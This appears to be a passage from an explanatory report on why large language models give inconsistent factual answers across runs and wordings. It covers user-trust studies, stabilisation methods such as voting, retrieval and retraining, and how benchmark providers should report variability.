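Agreement among the passages was very persuasive, even when they were wrong. Of the 16 people who began with the right answer and then read two or three passages that all named Germany, 15 switched to Germany. One dissenting passage made people less willing to follow the majority, but by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong, so it did not help them choose the right answer. Some people judged the passages by how logical or fluent they seemed, but a fluent passage can easily be false. The groups were small and answered a single question, so the exact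 rates may not carry over to other topics.

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, showed each of 19 people a single GPT-4 answer to a question and two sets of ten answers to the same question. They found no statistically significant effect on trust. In interviews, some participants took similar answers as a sign of accuracy. But one participant, who had asked who invented the lightbulb, thought the differing answers made the model look more knowledgeable because they contained more facts. An interface that only lists ten answers may therefore fail to convey uncertainty. A statement such as "6 of 10 answers were St. Louis" could be clearer.

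Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Some became more confident after it gave the same answer several times and less confident after it changed its answer. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people accepted it in nine. Noticing a conflict helped one participant, who saw ChatGPT change the year of Tesla's first car from 2008 to 2006, checked the details over three more rounds of questions and arrived at the correct answer.

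In a larger experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, which supports the idea that visible inconsistency reduces misplaced trust. The result is weaker evidence about conflicts between separate runs, because the contradictions were within a single response and only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one.

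### The comparison with human experts

Human experts also contradict themselves, so inconsistency alone isn't a reason to prefer a person to a model. A fair comparison would ask both the same questions twice, in different words, and give them the same access to reference works. This is hard to do with people, who may remember what they said the first time. The human raters' score in Humanity's First Exam comes from single attempts, so it measures their accuracy but not whether they would give the same answers again.

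Asking several people can remove errors that asking one model several times can't. The Association for Psychological Science's *Crowding Out Falsehoods* reports that Cameron Martel and colleagues found that politically balanced crowds of laypeople can identify low-quality sources nearly as accurately as professional fact-checkers. The idea is that different people's biases and errors tend to cancel out. Ten runs of one model cancel only the errors that vary between runs. Experts can also share misconceptions, such as when they all learned from the same outdated textbook, so the advantage of a group depends on how independent its members are.

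A stable error in a popular model also reaches more people than a single doctor's mistaken belief, which affects only that doctor's patients. But a tester can ask a model the same question a hundred times and measure its consistency precisely, which nobody can do with a doctor. Many people who ask a chatbot have no expert at hand, so their realistic alternative is often a web search. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, a 2024 study of people checking claims, participants relied too much on a model's explanations when these were wrong. Showing them arguments for both sides reduced this overreliance, but the results were not significantly better than with a search engine.

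### Relying on an answer at low and high stakes

How much checking an answer needs depends on the harm an error would do. In the example, 600 of the stable answers are right and 120 are wrong, so acting on one is worthwhile only if an error does less than five times as much harm as a right answer does good. For the unstable answers, the harm must be less than 0.56 times the good.

For a pub quiz or a first look at a topic, a single answer is usually enough. If an error would be annoying or cost a little money, the user can ask again in a new chat, with different wording and no mention of the first answer. If the two answers conflict, the user should treat the question as unanswered and look it up, instead of picking the answer that sounds better.

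To confirm the dose of a medicine, a legal deadline or a large payment, the user should read the relevant passage in a reliable source or ask a qualified person, even if the model gives the same answer every time. A link in the answer is not enough. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research showing that citations can increase trust even when they give weak support. In the smaller study by Kim and colleagues, participants overcame a wrong answer from ChatGPT 11 times, seven of them after checking sources. But in 4 of the 30 cases where participants checked sources, they still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer.

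Stable answers deserve extra suspicion when the question involves a popular misconception, an obscure person or place, or a rule that has recently changed. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of 192 users, recommends matching the amount of checking to the context. It cites a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

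An organisation that sends only the conflicting answers to a human reviewer will never discover the errors in its stable answers, so it should also have someone check a random sample of those. In the example, a sample of 100 stable answers would contain about 17 errors. If a reviewer found no errors in a sample of that size, the true error rate among stable answers could still be as high as 3%, which may be too high for medical doses.

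## Making answers more stable

A deployer (a person or company that builds a service on a model) can change settings in minutes. Combining several answers multiplies the running cost, searching documents adds another component to maintain, and retraining requires access to the model. Several of these methods make answers more stable without making them more accurate.

### Settings that hold an answer fixed

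| Setting | What it reduces | Main cost | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | Run-to-run variability | Little, where the model allows it | Rounding noise, effects of wording |
| Fixed seed | Run-to-run variability | Few providers still support it | Rounding noise, effects of wording |
| Pinned version | Drift caused by new models | Missed improvements, a later switch | Run-to-run variability, effects of wording |
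| Deterministic serving | Rounding noise | Slower answers, control of the servers | Effects of wording |
| Stored answers | All variation for one exact question | Answers that go out of date | Effects of wording |

Lowering the temperature can make answers much more stable. Pinhanez and colleagues found that a small Llama model answered 50% of questions consistently at a temperature of 1.0 and 79% at 0.3. A low temperature does not remove rounding noise, however.

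A fixed seed makes a model repeat the same random draw each time it gets the same question. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. With a fixed seed, about 700 answers will be right every time and about 300 will be wrong every time. Accuracy is still about 70%, but someone who repeats a question no longer sees the conflicting answers that might have prompted them to check. Setting the temperature to zero can also make a model repeat the same error every time. With either setting, a user who words the question differently may still get a different answer.

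Stored answers are most useful for a short list of important questions, such as the maximum dose of a medicine, because a person can check each answer before anyone sees it. The simplest system returns a stored answer only when the wording of the question matches exactly. Matching by meaning serves more users but can confuse similar questions. For example, a system asked "Which city did the Committee first choose for 1904?" might wrongly return St. Louis, the stored answer to the question about the host city. Each stored answer also needs a review date in case the facts change.

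#### How complete deterministic serving is

Besides varying the batch size, a busy server may split a long prompt into pieces of different sizes, or reuse work saved from an earlier request that began with the same words. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used serving program, produce identical token scores despite such changes. They tried two setups of each mode. Three of the four setups passed every comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, but all four failed some comparisons of every type with Gemma3-4B, a small Google model. One vLLM setup matched in only 193 of 296 batching tests.

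These tests compared scores down to the last bit, so a mismatch can leave the answer's wording unchanged. Qin and colleagues also built a serving program, which passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. Its guarantee covers one model on one fixed setup, and they note that a deterministic system can still be consistently wrong.

Estimates of how much repeatable answers slow a system differ widely. In *LLM-42* (2026), throughput fell by 56% when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, because the server had to run the whole batch through slower routines. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast routines and controls the size and shape of the work they receive, which gave 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant serving. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that its deterministic routines added only about 1.8% to response time. The three tests used different hardware and baselines,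 so deployers would need to measure the slowdown on their own systems.

### Voting over several runs

Majority voting uses more of the model's probabilities than a single draw does. If there are two possible answers, the runs are independent and each is right with probability $p$, a vote of five is right with probability

$$P_5 = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

| Chance that one run is right | Vote of 5 is right | Vote of 11 is right |
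|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 84% | 92% |
| 60% | 68% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 25% |

Taking a majority vote over several runs makes the more common of two answers even more common. If a model answers a question correctly in 70% of runs, a vote of five removes nearly half the errors. But if it is correct in only 40% of runs, voting adds errors while making the answers look steadier. The chance that two people get the same answer then rises from 52% with single runs to 57% with votes of five. If half of a service's questions are of the first kind and half of the second, votes of five raise overall accuracy only from 55% to about 58% and require five times the computation.

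When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. If a model answers St. Louis in 40% of runs, Chicago in 35% and Paris in 25%, St. Louis will nearly always win a vote over enough runs.

Voting over repeated runs of a single wording does not fix paraphrase instability and can make it worse. In the earlier example, the model answers St. Louis 60% of the time under one wording and 45% under another, so two people who use different wordings get different cities 51% of the time. If each person instead takes a vote of five runs, that rises to 53%, because voting makes St. Louis more likely under the first wording and Chicago more likely under the second. Voting across several wordings avoids this because everyone's answer then comes from a similar mix of wordings.

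#### Voting across wordings

The results of Faghih and colleagues show how such a vote might perform. The fair comparison for their majority labels is with the average accuracy of a single wording, because a user's own phrasing is just one of many. These changes are calculated from their figures for 13 models:

| Question set | Models that gained | Models that lost | Change in accuracy, in points |
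|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 13 | 0 | +2.0 to +5.1 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 3 | −1.1 to +2.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 8 | 5 | −2.3 to +2.3 |
| SimpleQA | 1 | 11 | −1.1 to +1.0 |

The pattern fits the arithmetic. On TruthfulQA, voting lowered accuracy for all five models that averaged below 40% and raised it for all eight that averaged above 43%. On SimpleQA, where most models are usually wrong, voting mostly removed their occasional right answers. A real vote might do somewhat better, because it would count each wrong answer separately, whereas these figures group all wrong answers together.

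### Letting the model reword the question

In self-paraphrasing, the model writes several versions of the question, reads them along with the original and gives one answer. This takes one request and some extra text, and requires no voting. Faghih and colleagues suggest that the extra wordings help a model retrieve facts it misses with the original wording. They also tried generating the paraphrases in a separate request and found no meaningful difference.

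They tested the method only on part of SimpleQA, so nobody can yet compare its gains across question sets. The figures are percentages of questions, and the rest got no answer:

| Model | Right before | Right after | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 | 41.8 | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 | 18.4 | 25.5 | 18.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2 | 12.3 | 39.5 | 68.2 |
| Llama-3 8B | 4.0 | 5.8 | 39.2 | 54.0 |
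| Qwen-3 8B | 2.7 | 4.0 | 48.3 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 21.8 |

Six of the seven models gave more right answers, which Faghih and colleagues count as an improvement. But five of those six mainly declined less often and guessed more. GPT-3.5's right answers rose by 3.1 points and its wrong answers by 28.7, so only about one in ten of its extra answers was right. The sixth, GPT-4.1, gave 2.4 points more right answers and almost no more wrong ones. The seventh, GPT-4o, became more cautious.

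The experiment also did not measure stability. Testing whether self-paraphrasing reduces paraphrase instability would require running it on several wordings of each question and comparing the final answers.

### Giving the model documents to read

With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the question, so the model can take the answer from the text instead of recalling it. Unlike voting, this can correct an error that the model repeats every time. Ganesh and colleagues gave their models passages from Wikipedia and found a significant shift towards answers that were both right and consistent. Some stable errors also became unstable, while a smaller number of unstable errors became stable.

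They traced much of the new instability to the search. Each question had ten paraphrases, and their search tool, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the query. They counted how often at least two paraphrases of a question brought up different documents. The ranges cover 16 models:

| Answers with retrieval | Wiki-FACTOR | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | 24% to 29% | 80% to 92% |
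| Stable and wrong | 42% to 46% | 85% to 91% |
| Unstable | 69% to 75% | 88% to 95% |

On Wiki-FACTOR, changes in the documents are clearly correlated with unstable answers. On FEVER, a set of claims to judge true or false, the documents changed for nearly every question, even those with stable, correct answers, so a different document often supports the same answer. Vague questions or faults in the unchecked paraphrases could also cause both the document changes and the unstable answers.

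In one example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct without documents mostly gave 1992 as the year the bar owner Tarracino retired. The correct year is 1989. With retrieval, some paraphrases of the question brought up a page with the correct year, and the model gave that year instead, but other paraphrases didn't bring up the page. The agreement rate fell from 0.82 to 0.45, even though a user's chance of getting the right year went up. In another example, the model had been mostly right, and unrelated documents led it to wrong answers under some wordings.

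*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) separates the effects of retrieved documents and question wording. Llama-3.1-8B answered five paraphrases of each question, first using the documents retrieved for each paraphrase, then using the same documents for all five. A judge model scored how closely the answers agreed. Document overlap is the number of documents two searches share, divided by the total number of different documents they found.

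| Question set | Document overlap | Agreement, own documents | Agreement, same documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 33% | 78% | 89% |
| HotpotQA | 46% | 63% | 72% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 52% | 66% | 76% |
| MuSiQue | 37% | 48% | 70% |
| ELI5 (long answers) | 27% | 63% | 74% |
| Natural Questions (long answers) | 39% | 53% | 68% |

Keeping the documents the same removed between a quarter and a half of the disagreement. The model's own sensitivity to wording accounts for the rest. The search tool in this test already compared meanings instead of counting shared words, so switching to that more modern kind of search does not solve the problem. A deployer could search with several rewordings of a question and pool the results. This should make the documents more alike from user to user, but it requires more searches and gives the model more text to read.

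### Training a model to answer every wording alike

A developer who can retrain the model can address the effect of wording directly, usually by showing the model several wordings of each question and rewarding the same correct answer to all of them.

In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) built a training set from multiple-choice questions. Two commercial models each paraphrased every question, and Llama-3.1-8B answered the original and both paraphrases with the options in eight different orders. Choi kept the questions that Llama answered correctly in all eight orders for only one or two of the three wordings. Choi then trained three small models to restate a question, write a paraphrase, check that the same option is still correct and give the correct answer.

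Choi's measure of consistency is the negative base-2 logarithm of the average standard deviation in accuracy across the three wordings. The table converts it back to that standard deviation, in percentage points, so lower is steadier:

| Model and subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 78.1% | 79.8% | 22.0 | 16.2 |
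| Mistral-7B, general knowledge | 69.7% | 73.5% | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 80.2% | 82.1% | 13.9 | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 73.8% | 68.5% | 26.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 34.4% | 40.5% | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 94.2% | 95.1% | 4.5 | 3.5 |

On general knowledge, all three models became steadier and more accurate. In mathematics, Llama became steadier but lost 5.3 points of accuracy, while Mistral became more accurate but less steady. At test time, only the retrained models were instructed to paraphrase the question first. Some of the improvement may therefore come from that instruction, which a deployer could try without any training.

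#### Training on the wordings that cause errors

*Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward to train a separate model to write paraphrases that make an answering model fail. A paraphrase gets no reward if a judge model finds that its meaning has changed, or if the answering model still gets the question right. Otherwise, the reward is higher if the paraphrase differs more from the others and causes a clearer error. On TruthfulQA questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly, a single paraphrase from the trained model produced an error 55% of the time, compared with 34% before training.

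Yu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on these difficult paraphrases, each paired with the correct answer. They tested it with eight paraphrases per question from each of four models. With paraphrases from one of these, DeepSeek-V3, the results were:

| Measure | SimpleQuestions before | SimpleQuestions after | PopQA before | PopQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 21.6% | 26.3% | 15.9% | 17.9% |
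| Right on every wording | 5.7% | 18.3% | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Right on at least one wording | 42.0% | 36.0% | 26.5% | 24.5% |

With all four sources of paraphrases, the share of questions answered correctly in every wording rose, by 8 to 13 points on SimpleQuestions, which supplied the training questions, and by 3 to 5 points on PopQA, a different set of factual questions. This is good evidence that training can make answers more stable across paraphrases. It is weaker evidence that the paraphrases' difficulty helped, because Yu and colleagues did not report a comparison with a model trained on ordinary paraphrases, which might have improved just as much.

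#### When the reward is for agreement alone

Correct answers are expensive to collect, so developers may be tempted to reward agreement alone. Suppose a model wrongly answers Chicago to 60% of the paraphrases of the Olympic question and St. Louis to the other 40%. If an answer's reward is the share of other answers that match it, Chicago earns about 0.6 and St. Louis 0.4. Training then makes Chicago more common, which raises its reward further, until the model gives Chicago every time. The result resembles a majority vote built permanently into the model, and it removes the disagreement that could have warned a user about the error.

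*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* tested this kind of reward, measuring agreement by the words that answers share. For Qwen-2.5-3B on TriviaQA, three versions of the reward gave these results:

| Reward | Answers that exactly match the key | Agreement across paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 51.5% | 79.0% |
| Accuracy only | 54.0% | 75.0% |
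| Both | 60.0% | 81.8% |

Rewarding agreement alone gave the lowest accuracy, and adding correct answers to the reward improved both columns. On questions with long answers, the researchers rewarded Llama-3.1-8B for agreement without using an answer key. They also penalized it for moving too far from the original model, so that it could not earn the reward with empty but uniform answers. With this penalty, judged accuracy did not collapse. It rose from 74% to 78% on ELI5 and fell from 61% to 59% on Natural Questions.

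Other results suggest that some wrong answers do become entrenched, even when training uses correct answers. In the test by Yu and colleagues, the share of SimpleQuestions items that Qwen3-8B got wrong in every wording rose from 58% to 64%. The model may have given different wrong answers to different wordings, so this is not a count of self-consistent errors, which none of these training studies reports. A developer can count them before and after training by checking which questions get the same wrong answer in every wording. If the number rises, the model has become more stable partly by repeating its mistakes.

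## How providers should report run-to-run variability

Average accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change, so a buyer can judge a model's consistency only if someone repeats the test and publishes what varied.

### What providers and testers publish now

Most published scores come from a single run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) says this approach "has become standard practice across research papers, model releases, and community leaderboards", and that authors too rarely state how many runs a score is based on.

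An exception is Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, a page on which the independent testing company lists the number of runs for each of the nine tests in version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index:

| Test | Questions or tasks | Runs of each | Share of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | 3,000 | 1 | 15% |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 1 | 5% |
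| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 3 | 15% |
| GDP.pdf | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| AA-Briefcase | 91 | 1 | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 3 | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 3 | 10% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 | 5 | 10% |

The company mostly repeats the small tests, which is a sensible use of a limited budget. But tests that it runs once make up 45% of the index, including the two that matter most for factual answers. These are AA-Omniscience, which scores accuracy and hallucination on 3,000 open questions, and HLE-Diamond, half of which tests knowledge. With only one answer per question, neither can show how often a model would change its answer.

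Google DeepMind went further with Humanity's First Exam. The main score depends on whether a model repeatedly answers the same prompts correctly, but few of those prompts test factual recall.

Reported error margins may cover only part of the uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises two well-known examples. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models gave intervals that can be calculated from the accuracy and the number of questions alone, so they add no information about variation between repeated runs. The 2026 paper on Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work in a computer's command line, based its intervals only on variation between runs and left out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

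### Two sources of error in a benchmark score

A model's test score depends partly on which of the possible questions the test includes and which of its possible answers the model gives. Evan Miller explained the statistics of both for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), and recommended averaging over several answers per question. Miller gave no data on how much averaging helps, so Wang measured the errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models.

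Suppose a model gets 70% of 500 questions right. The variance of one right-or-wrong result is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Suppose also that 0.15 of this comes from differences between questions, because the model finds some harder than others, and 0.06 from differences between answers to the same question. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. With $N$ questions and $R$ runs, it is

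$$\text{SE}_{\text{similar questions}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.15 + 0.06/R}{N}} \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{these questions}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.06/R}{N}}$$

In percentage points, that gives:

| The claim is about | One run | Five runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions of this kind | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| These exact 500 questions | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

A provider that wants to report how well a model answers questions on a topic such as sports history needs the figure in the first row. Running the questions five times hardly improves that figure. Asking 1,000 questions once each would reduce it to 1.4 points, with far fewer requests.

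The second row is right when the list of questions itself is what matters. Wang's examples include a driving test whose questions are public. The same applies to a hospital that has approved 500 questions about medicines for its chatbot, and to anyone who asks a fixed set of questions every month to check for drift.

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. After five runs, the interval is 66.5% to 73.5% for questions of this kind and 69% to 71% for these exact questions. If a provider publishes the narrower interval next to a general claim, as Wang says the Terminal-Bench paper did, the score will look nearly four times as precise as it is.

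A model that never changes its answers still has an uncertain score. Wang describes two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions the same way every time, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Repeating the test would show no variation, but a different 100 questions could easily reverse the order. Repeating a small test doesn't remove this uncertainty. If a model always solves half of Terminal-Bench 4.0's 66 tasks and never solves the others, its score has a standard error of 6.2 points as an estimate of its performance on tasks of that kind.

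Lowering the temperature can therefore make a score look more reliable than it is. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that the total error was similar at temperatures 0.8 and 0.2, but most of it came from the answers at 0.8 and from the questions at 0.2.

#### Getting a disagreement rate from the same data

The probability that one of two runs gets a question right and the other gets it wrong is twice the part of the variance that comes from answers. In the example, that is 2 × 0.06, or 12%. Any provider that has run a test at least twice can publish this figure without sending another request.

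Providers should calculate run-to-run variability question by question. With five runs, the standard deviation of the five overall scores will typically be off by about a third. Wang simulated a test with 100 questions, five runs and answers decided by coin tosses, and found that estimates of the variance based on overall scores had about 500 times the variance of question-by-question estimates.

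The overall scores are still worth publishing. The question-by-question method assumes that chance affects each question separately. If the five overall scores vary much more than this method predicts, something such as a fault on the provider's servers may have affected whole runs.

Repeated answers to the same question are not independent results. Treating five runs of 500 questions as 2,500 independent results would give a standard error of 0.9 points instead of 1.8. Counting each paraphrase as a separate question is the same mistake. Miller's paper includes a correction for groups of related questions.

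### Comparing two models

Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another, so if two models answer the same questions, much of the error from the choice of questions cancels out when a tester subtracts one score from the other. The random variation in answers doesn't cancel, because each model's answers vary independently.

Suppose the second model has the same variances as the first, and the two models' success rates on individual questions have a correlation of 0.8. The part of the variance due to questions is then 0.15 + 0.15 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.06, and the part due to answers is 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12.

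| Method of comparison | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for significance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring that the questions are the same, one run | 2.9 points | 5.7 points |
| Question by question, one run | 1.9 points | 3.7 points |
| Question by question, five runs | 1.3 points | 2.5 points |

Five runs reduced the error in a single model's score by only about a tenth, but they reduced the error in the comparison by about a third. According to Wang, this is typical, because in most tests the randomness in models' answers contributes more to the error in a comparison than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that score about 50% need to be 11 points apart to be distinguished under the cruder analysis, but only 2 to 4 points apart when they are compared question by question and their results are averaged over many runs.

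Outsiders can make such comparisons only if they have the results for each question. Wang asks the organisations that run leaderboards to release them, ideally with several answers per question.

#### How much agents vary

Agents take many steps, and an early difference can change the steps that follow. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open models on 500 software repair tasks, using two programs to connect each model to its tools. They tested every combination ten times at temperature zero and ten times at the model's recommended temperature, for 60,000 attempts in all.

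Across the 12 setups, the gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. A developer who ran an agent only once could have reported any of its ten scores. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. One run then used a narrow search and failed, while the other used a broader search and succeeded.

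The median standard deviation between runs was only 1.5 points, but on 500 tasks, two runs would still disagree on roughly a fifth of them if chance affects each task separately. One agent succeeded in 34.4% of attempts on average, but it would have solved only 15.5% of tasks in all five attempts.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a real gain of 2 points takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes 36. These figures cover only the variation between runs, so nine runs can show which agent is better at these 500 tasks, but not which is better at repairing software in general. The ranges also shouldn't be applied to short factual answers, which give a model far fewer chances to diverge.

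### What official bodies and researchers recommend

In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. The report distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", meaning accuracy on the exact questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", meaning accuracy on all questions of that kind. Evaluators should say which of the two a score estimates.

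They tested 22 models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models. In a simple version, each model $m$ has an ability $a_m$ and each question $q$ a difficulty $b_q$, and the probability $p$ of a right answer follows

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a_m - b_q$$

The method treats question difficulties as random draws from a bell curve, which lets the result apply to questions outside the test. A model with an ability of 1.5 has an 82% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, 62% at difficulty 1 and 38% at difficulty 2. When the assumptions fit the data, the method gives narrower intervals than a simple average.

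It can also show differences that don't appear in the average. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, describes two sets of problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One involved reading small tables and the other judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic problem, but their accuracy varied more from one table question to the next. Someone using a model to read tables could therefore learn which questions it tends to get wrong, which would be harder with the logic problems.

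*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses mixed models to estimate how consistency varies with conditions such as the use of web search.

The other NIST document, AI 800-2, gives practical advice on running benchmarks and reporting the results. NIST announced the first public draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on January 30, 2026, and set a March 31 deadline for comments. It does not appear to have issued a final version.

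Rabanser and colleagues, who developed the agent reliability measures, responded to the draft in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators that still links to NIST's January draft. The network is a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, and its members include the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Singapore's AI safety institute hosts a copy of the guide.

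#### Where the recommendations differ

The recommendations differ most on repeated runs. The Princeton University researchers say the NIST draft treats the number of runs mainly as a tradeoff between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and used five per task in their own work. The international network recommends several runs but sets no number, leaving evaluators to balance the benefit against their budget. Bjarnason and colleagues would calculate the number of runs from the smallest improvement the test needs to detect.

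This disagreement comes partly from different aims. Evaluators who want only an average can often skip repeat runs, as the fall from 2.0 to 1.8 points shows. But measuring consistency requires at least two runs, no matter how large the test is.

The advice on wording also differs. The network allows evaluators to adjust their prompts to get a model's best performance, as long as they do this on questions left out of the final test. The Princeton researchers want evaluators to reword the instructions and report how performance changes. A provider should say which method it used, because the first shows what a model can do with a well-chosen prompt, while the second is closer to what people get when they type their own.

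The network's guide gives more detail on settings and grading. It tells evaluators to record the model version, the company serving the model, the temperature, the reasoning effort and the prompt templates, and to report standard errors or intervals. It also tells them to compare an automatic judge's decisions with people's decisions on a representative sample. Grading matters, according to the Princeton researchers, because errors in answer keys can distort measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy.

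The Princeton comment is the stricter of the two about claims. It says that nobody should present a single run as proof of reliable capability, or assume that a more accurate model is also more consistent. It also says that reports should state whether a system will assist a person or work alone, because 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but too low for a system working alone. Neither document calls for reporting how often a model repeats the same wrong answer, a kind of error that repeated runs can't flag.

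### A model disclosure

The disclosure below combines these recommendations with measures from earlier studies. No official body has adopted it, and all the numbers are invented. The test covers 500 factual questions. A question counts as mostly right if the model answered it correctly in at least three of the five runs that used the original wording.

| Item | Invented entry | Based on |
|---|---|---|
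| Version and dates | Example-4, pinned version of September 15, 2026; tested October 5 to 9 | International network |
| Settings | Temperature fixed at 1.0, medium reasoning effort, web search off, no system prompt | International network |
| Wordings | The original and four paraphrases of each question, all checked by people | Princeton University |
| Runs | Five per wording, 12,500 answers in total | Princeton University |
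| Accuracy, original wording | 70.0%, with a standard error of 1.8 points for similar questions and 0.5 for these | Keller and colleagues |
| Spread across runs | Five runs scored from 68.8% to 71.0%; two runs disagree on 12% of questions | Wang |
| Right in all five runs (pass^5), original wording | 55.2% of questions | Bjarnason and colleagues |
| Right in all 25 answers | 42.4% of questions | Faghih and colleagues |
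| Flip rate | 7.0%, or 25 of the 356 questions that were mostly right | Faghih and colleagues |
| Stable errors | 54 of the 144 other questions (37.5%) got the same wrong answer all 25 times | Ganesh and colleagues |
| Judge error | People disagreed with the judge model on 8 of 400 answers (2%) | International network |
| Product or developer interface | Developer interface; on a sample of 100 questions, it got 71 right and the chat app 76 | OpenAI's objection to Full Fact's trial |

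The model answered only 55% of questions correctly in all five runs, and only 42% when the wording also changed. Many buyers would take its 70% accuracy to mean that it gets the same 70% of questions right every time. The flip rate is low because it excludes occasional errors that leave the majority answer right.

The row on stable errors also shows how far to trust agreement between runs. The model gave the same answer all 25 times to 266 questions, and it got 212 of them right and 54, or about one in five, wrong.

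If a model answers each question 25 times and the judge randomly misgrades 2% of the answers, about 40% of the questions that the model always got right would look unstable. The provider should therefore say whether the judge graded each distinct answer only once or graded every repeat separately.

A provider could raise pass^5 by storing answers and returning them for repeated questions, without improving the model. Publishing all the rows makes this easier to spot than publishing a single consistency score, because the results across wordings would improve much less than pass^5.

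### Objections to fuller reporting

#### It costs too much

Bjarnason and colleagues accept that repeated runs are a burden for academic groups, but argue that basing decisions on noise is worse in the long run. For short factual questions, the burden is small. If an answer costs one cent, the 12,500 answers in the example cost $125. Checking 2,000 paraphrases at a minute each would take a person about 33 hours, but the provider can reuse the paraphrases for later models.

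Testers with large question sets can repeat just a sample. If Artificial Analysis asked a random tenth of the AA-Omniscience questions a second time, that would add 300 answers to the original 3,000. If the two runs disagreed on 36 of those questions, the estimated disagreement rate would be 12%, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 16%, which is precise enough for a first published figure.

Statistical models can also get more information from a few runs. The usual formula for pass^k needs at least $k$ runs of each question, so five runs cannot give pass^10. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) avoids this limit by estimating how success rates are distributed across a test's tasks, using a blend of flexible curves called beta distributions. With five runs per task, its estimates closely followed those from 80 runs. The method should be less reliable for very rare errors. A model that succeeds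 99% of the time is almost as likely to get five out of five right as one that succeeds 99.9% of the time, so an estimate of pass^100 would depend heavily on the assumed curves.

#### Users can't control the settings

Providers should report the settings used in their tests even when users can't change them. Some providers fix the temperature, and chat apps hide most of their settings. Users then have to live with the variation these settings cause, and only the provider can tell them how large it is. The tests should therefore use the settings that customers get.

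Setting the temperature to zero to make results look more consistent can change the score. In one of the setups that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, an agent solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, and the standard deviation was 1.0 point at both.

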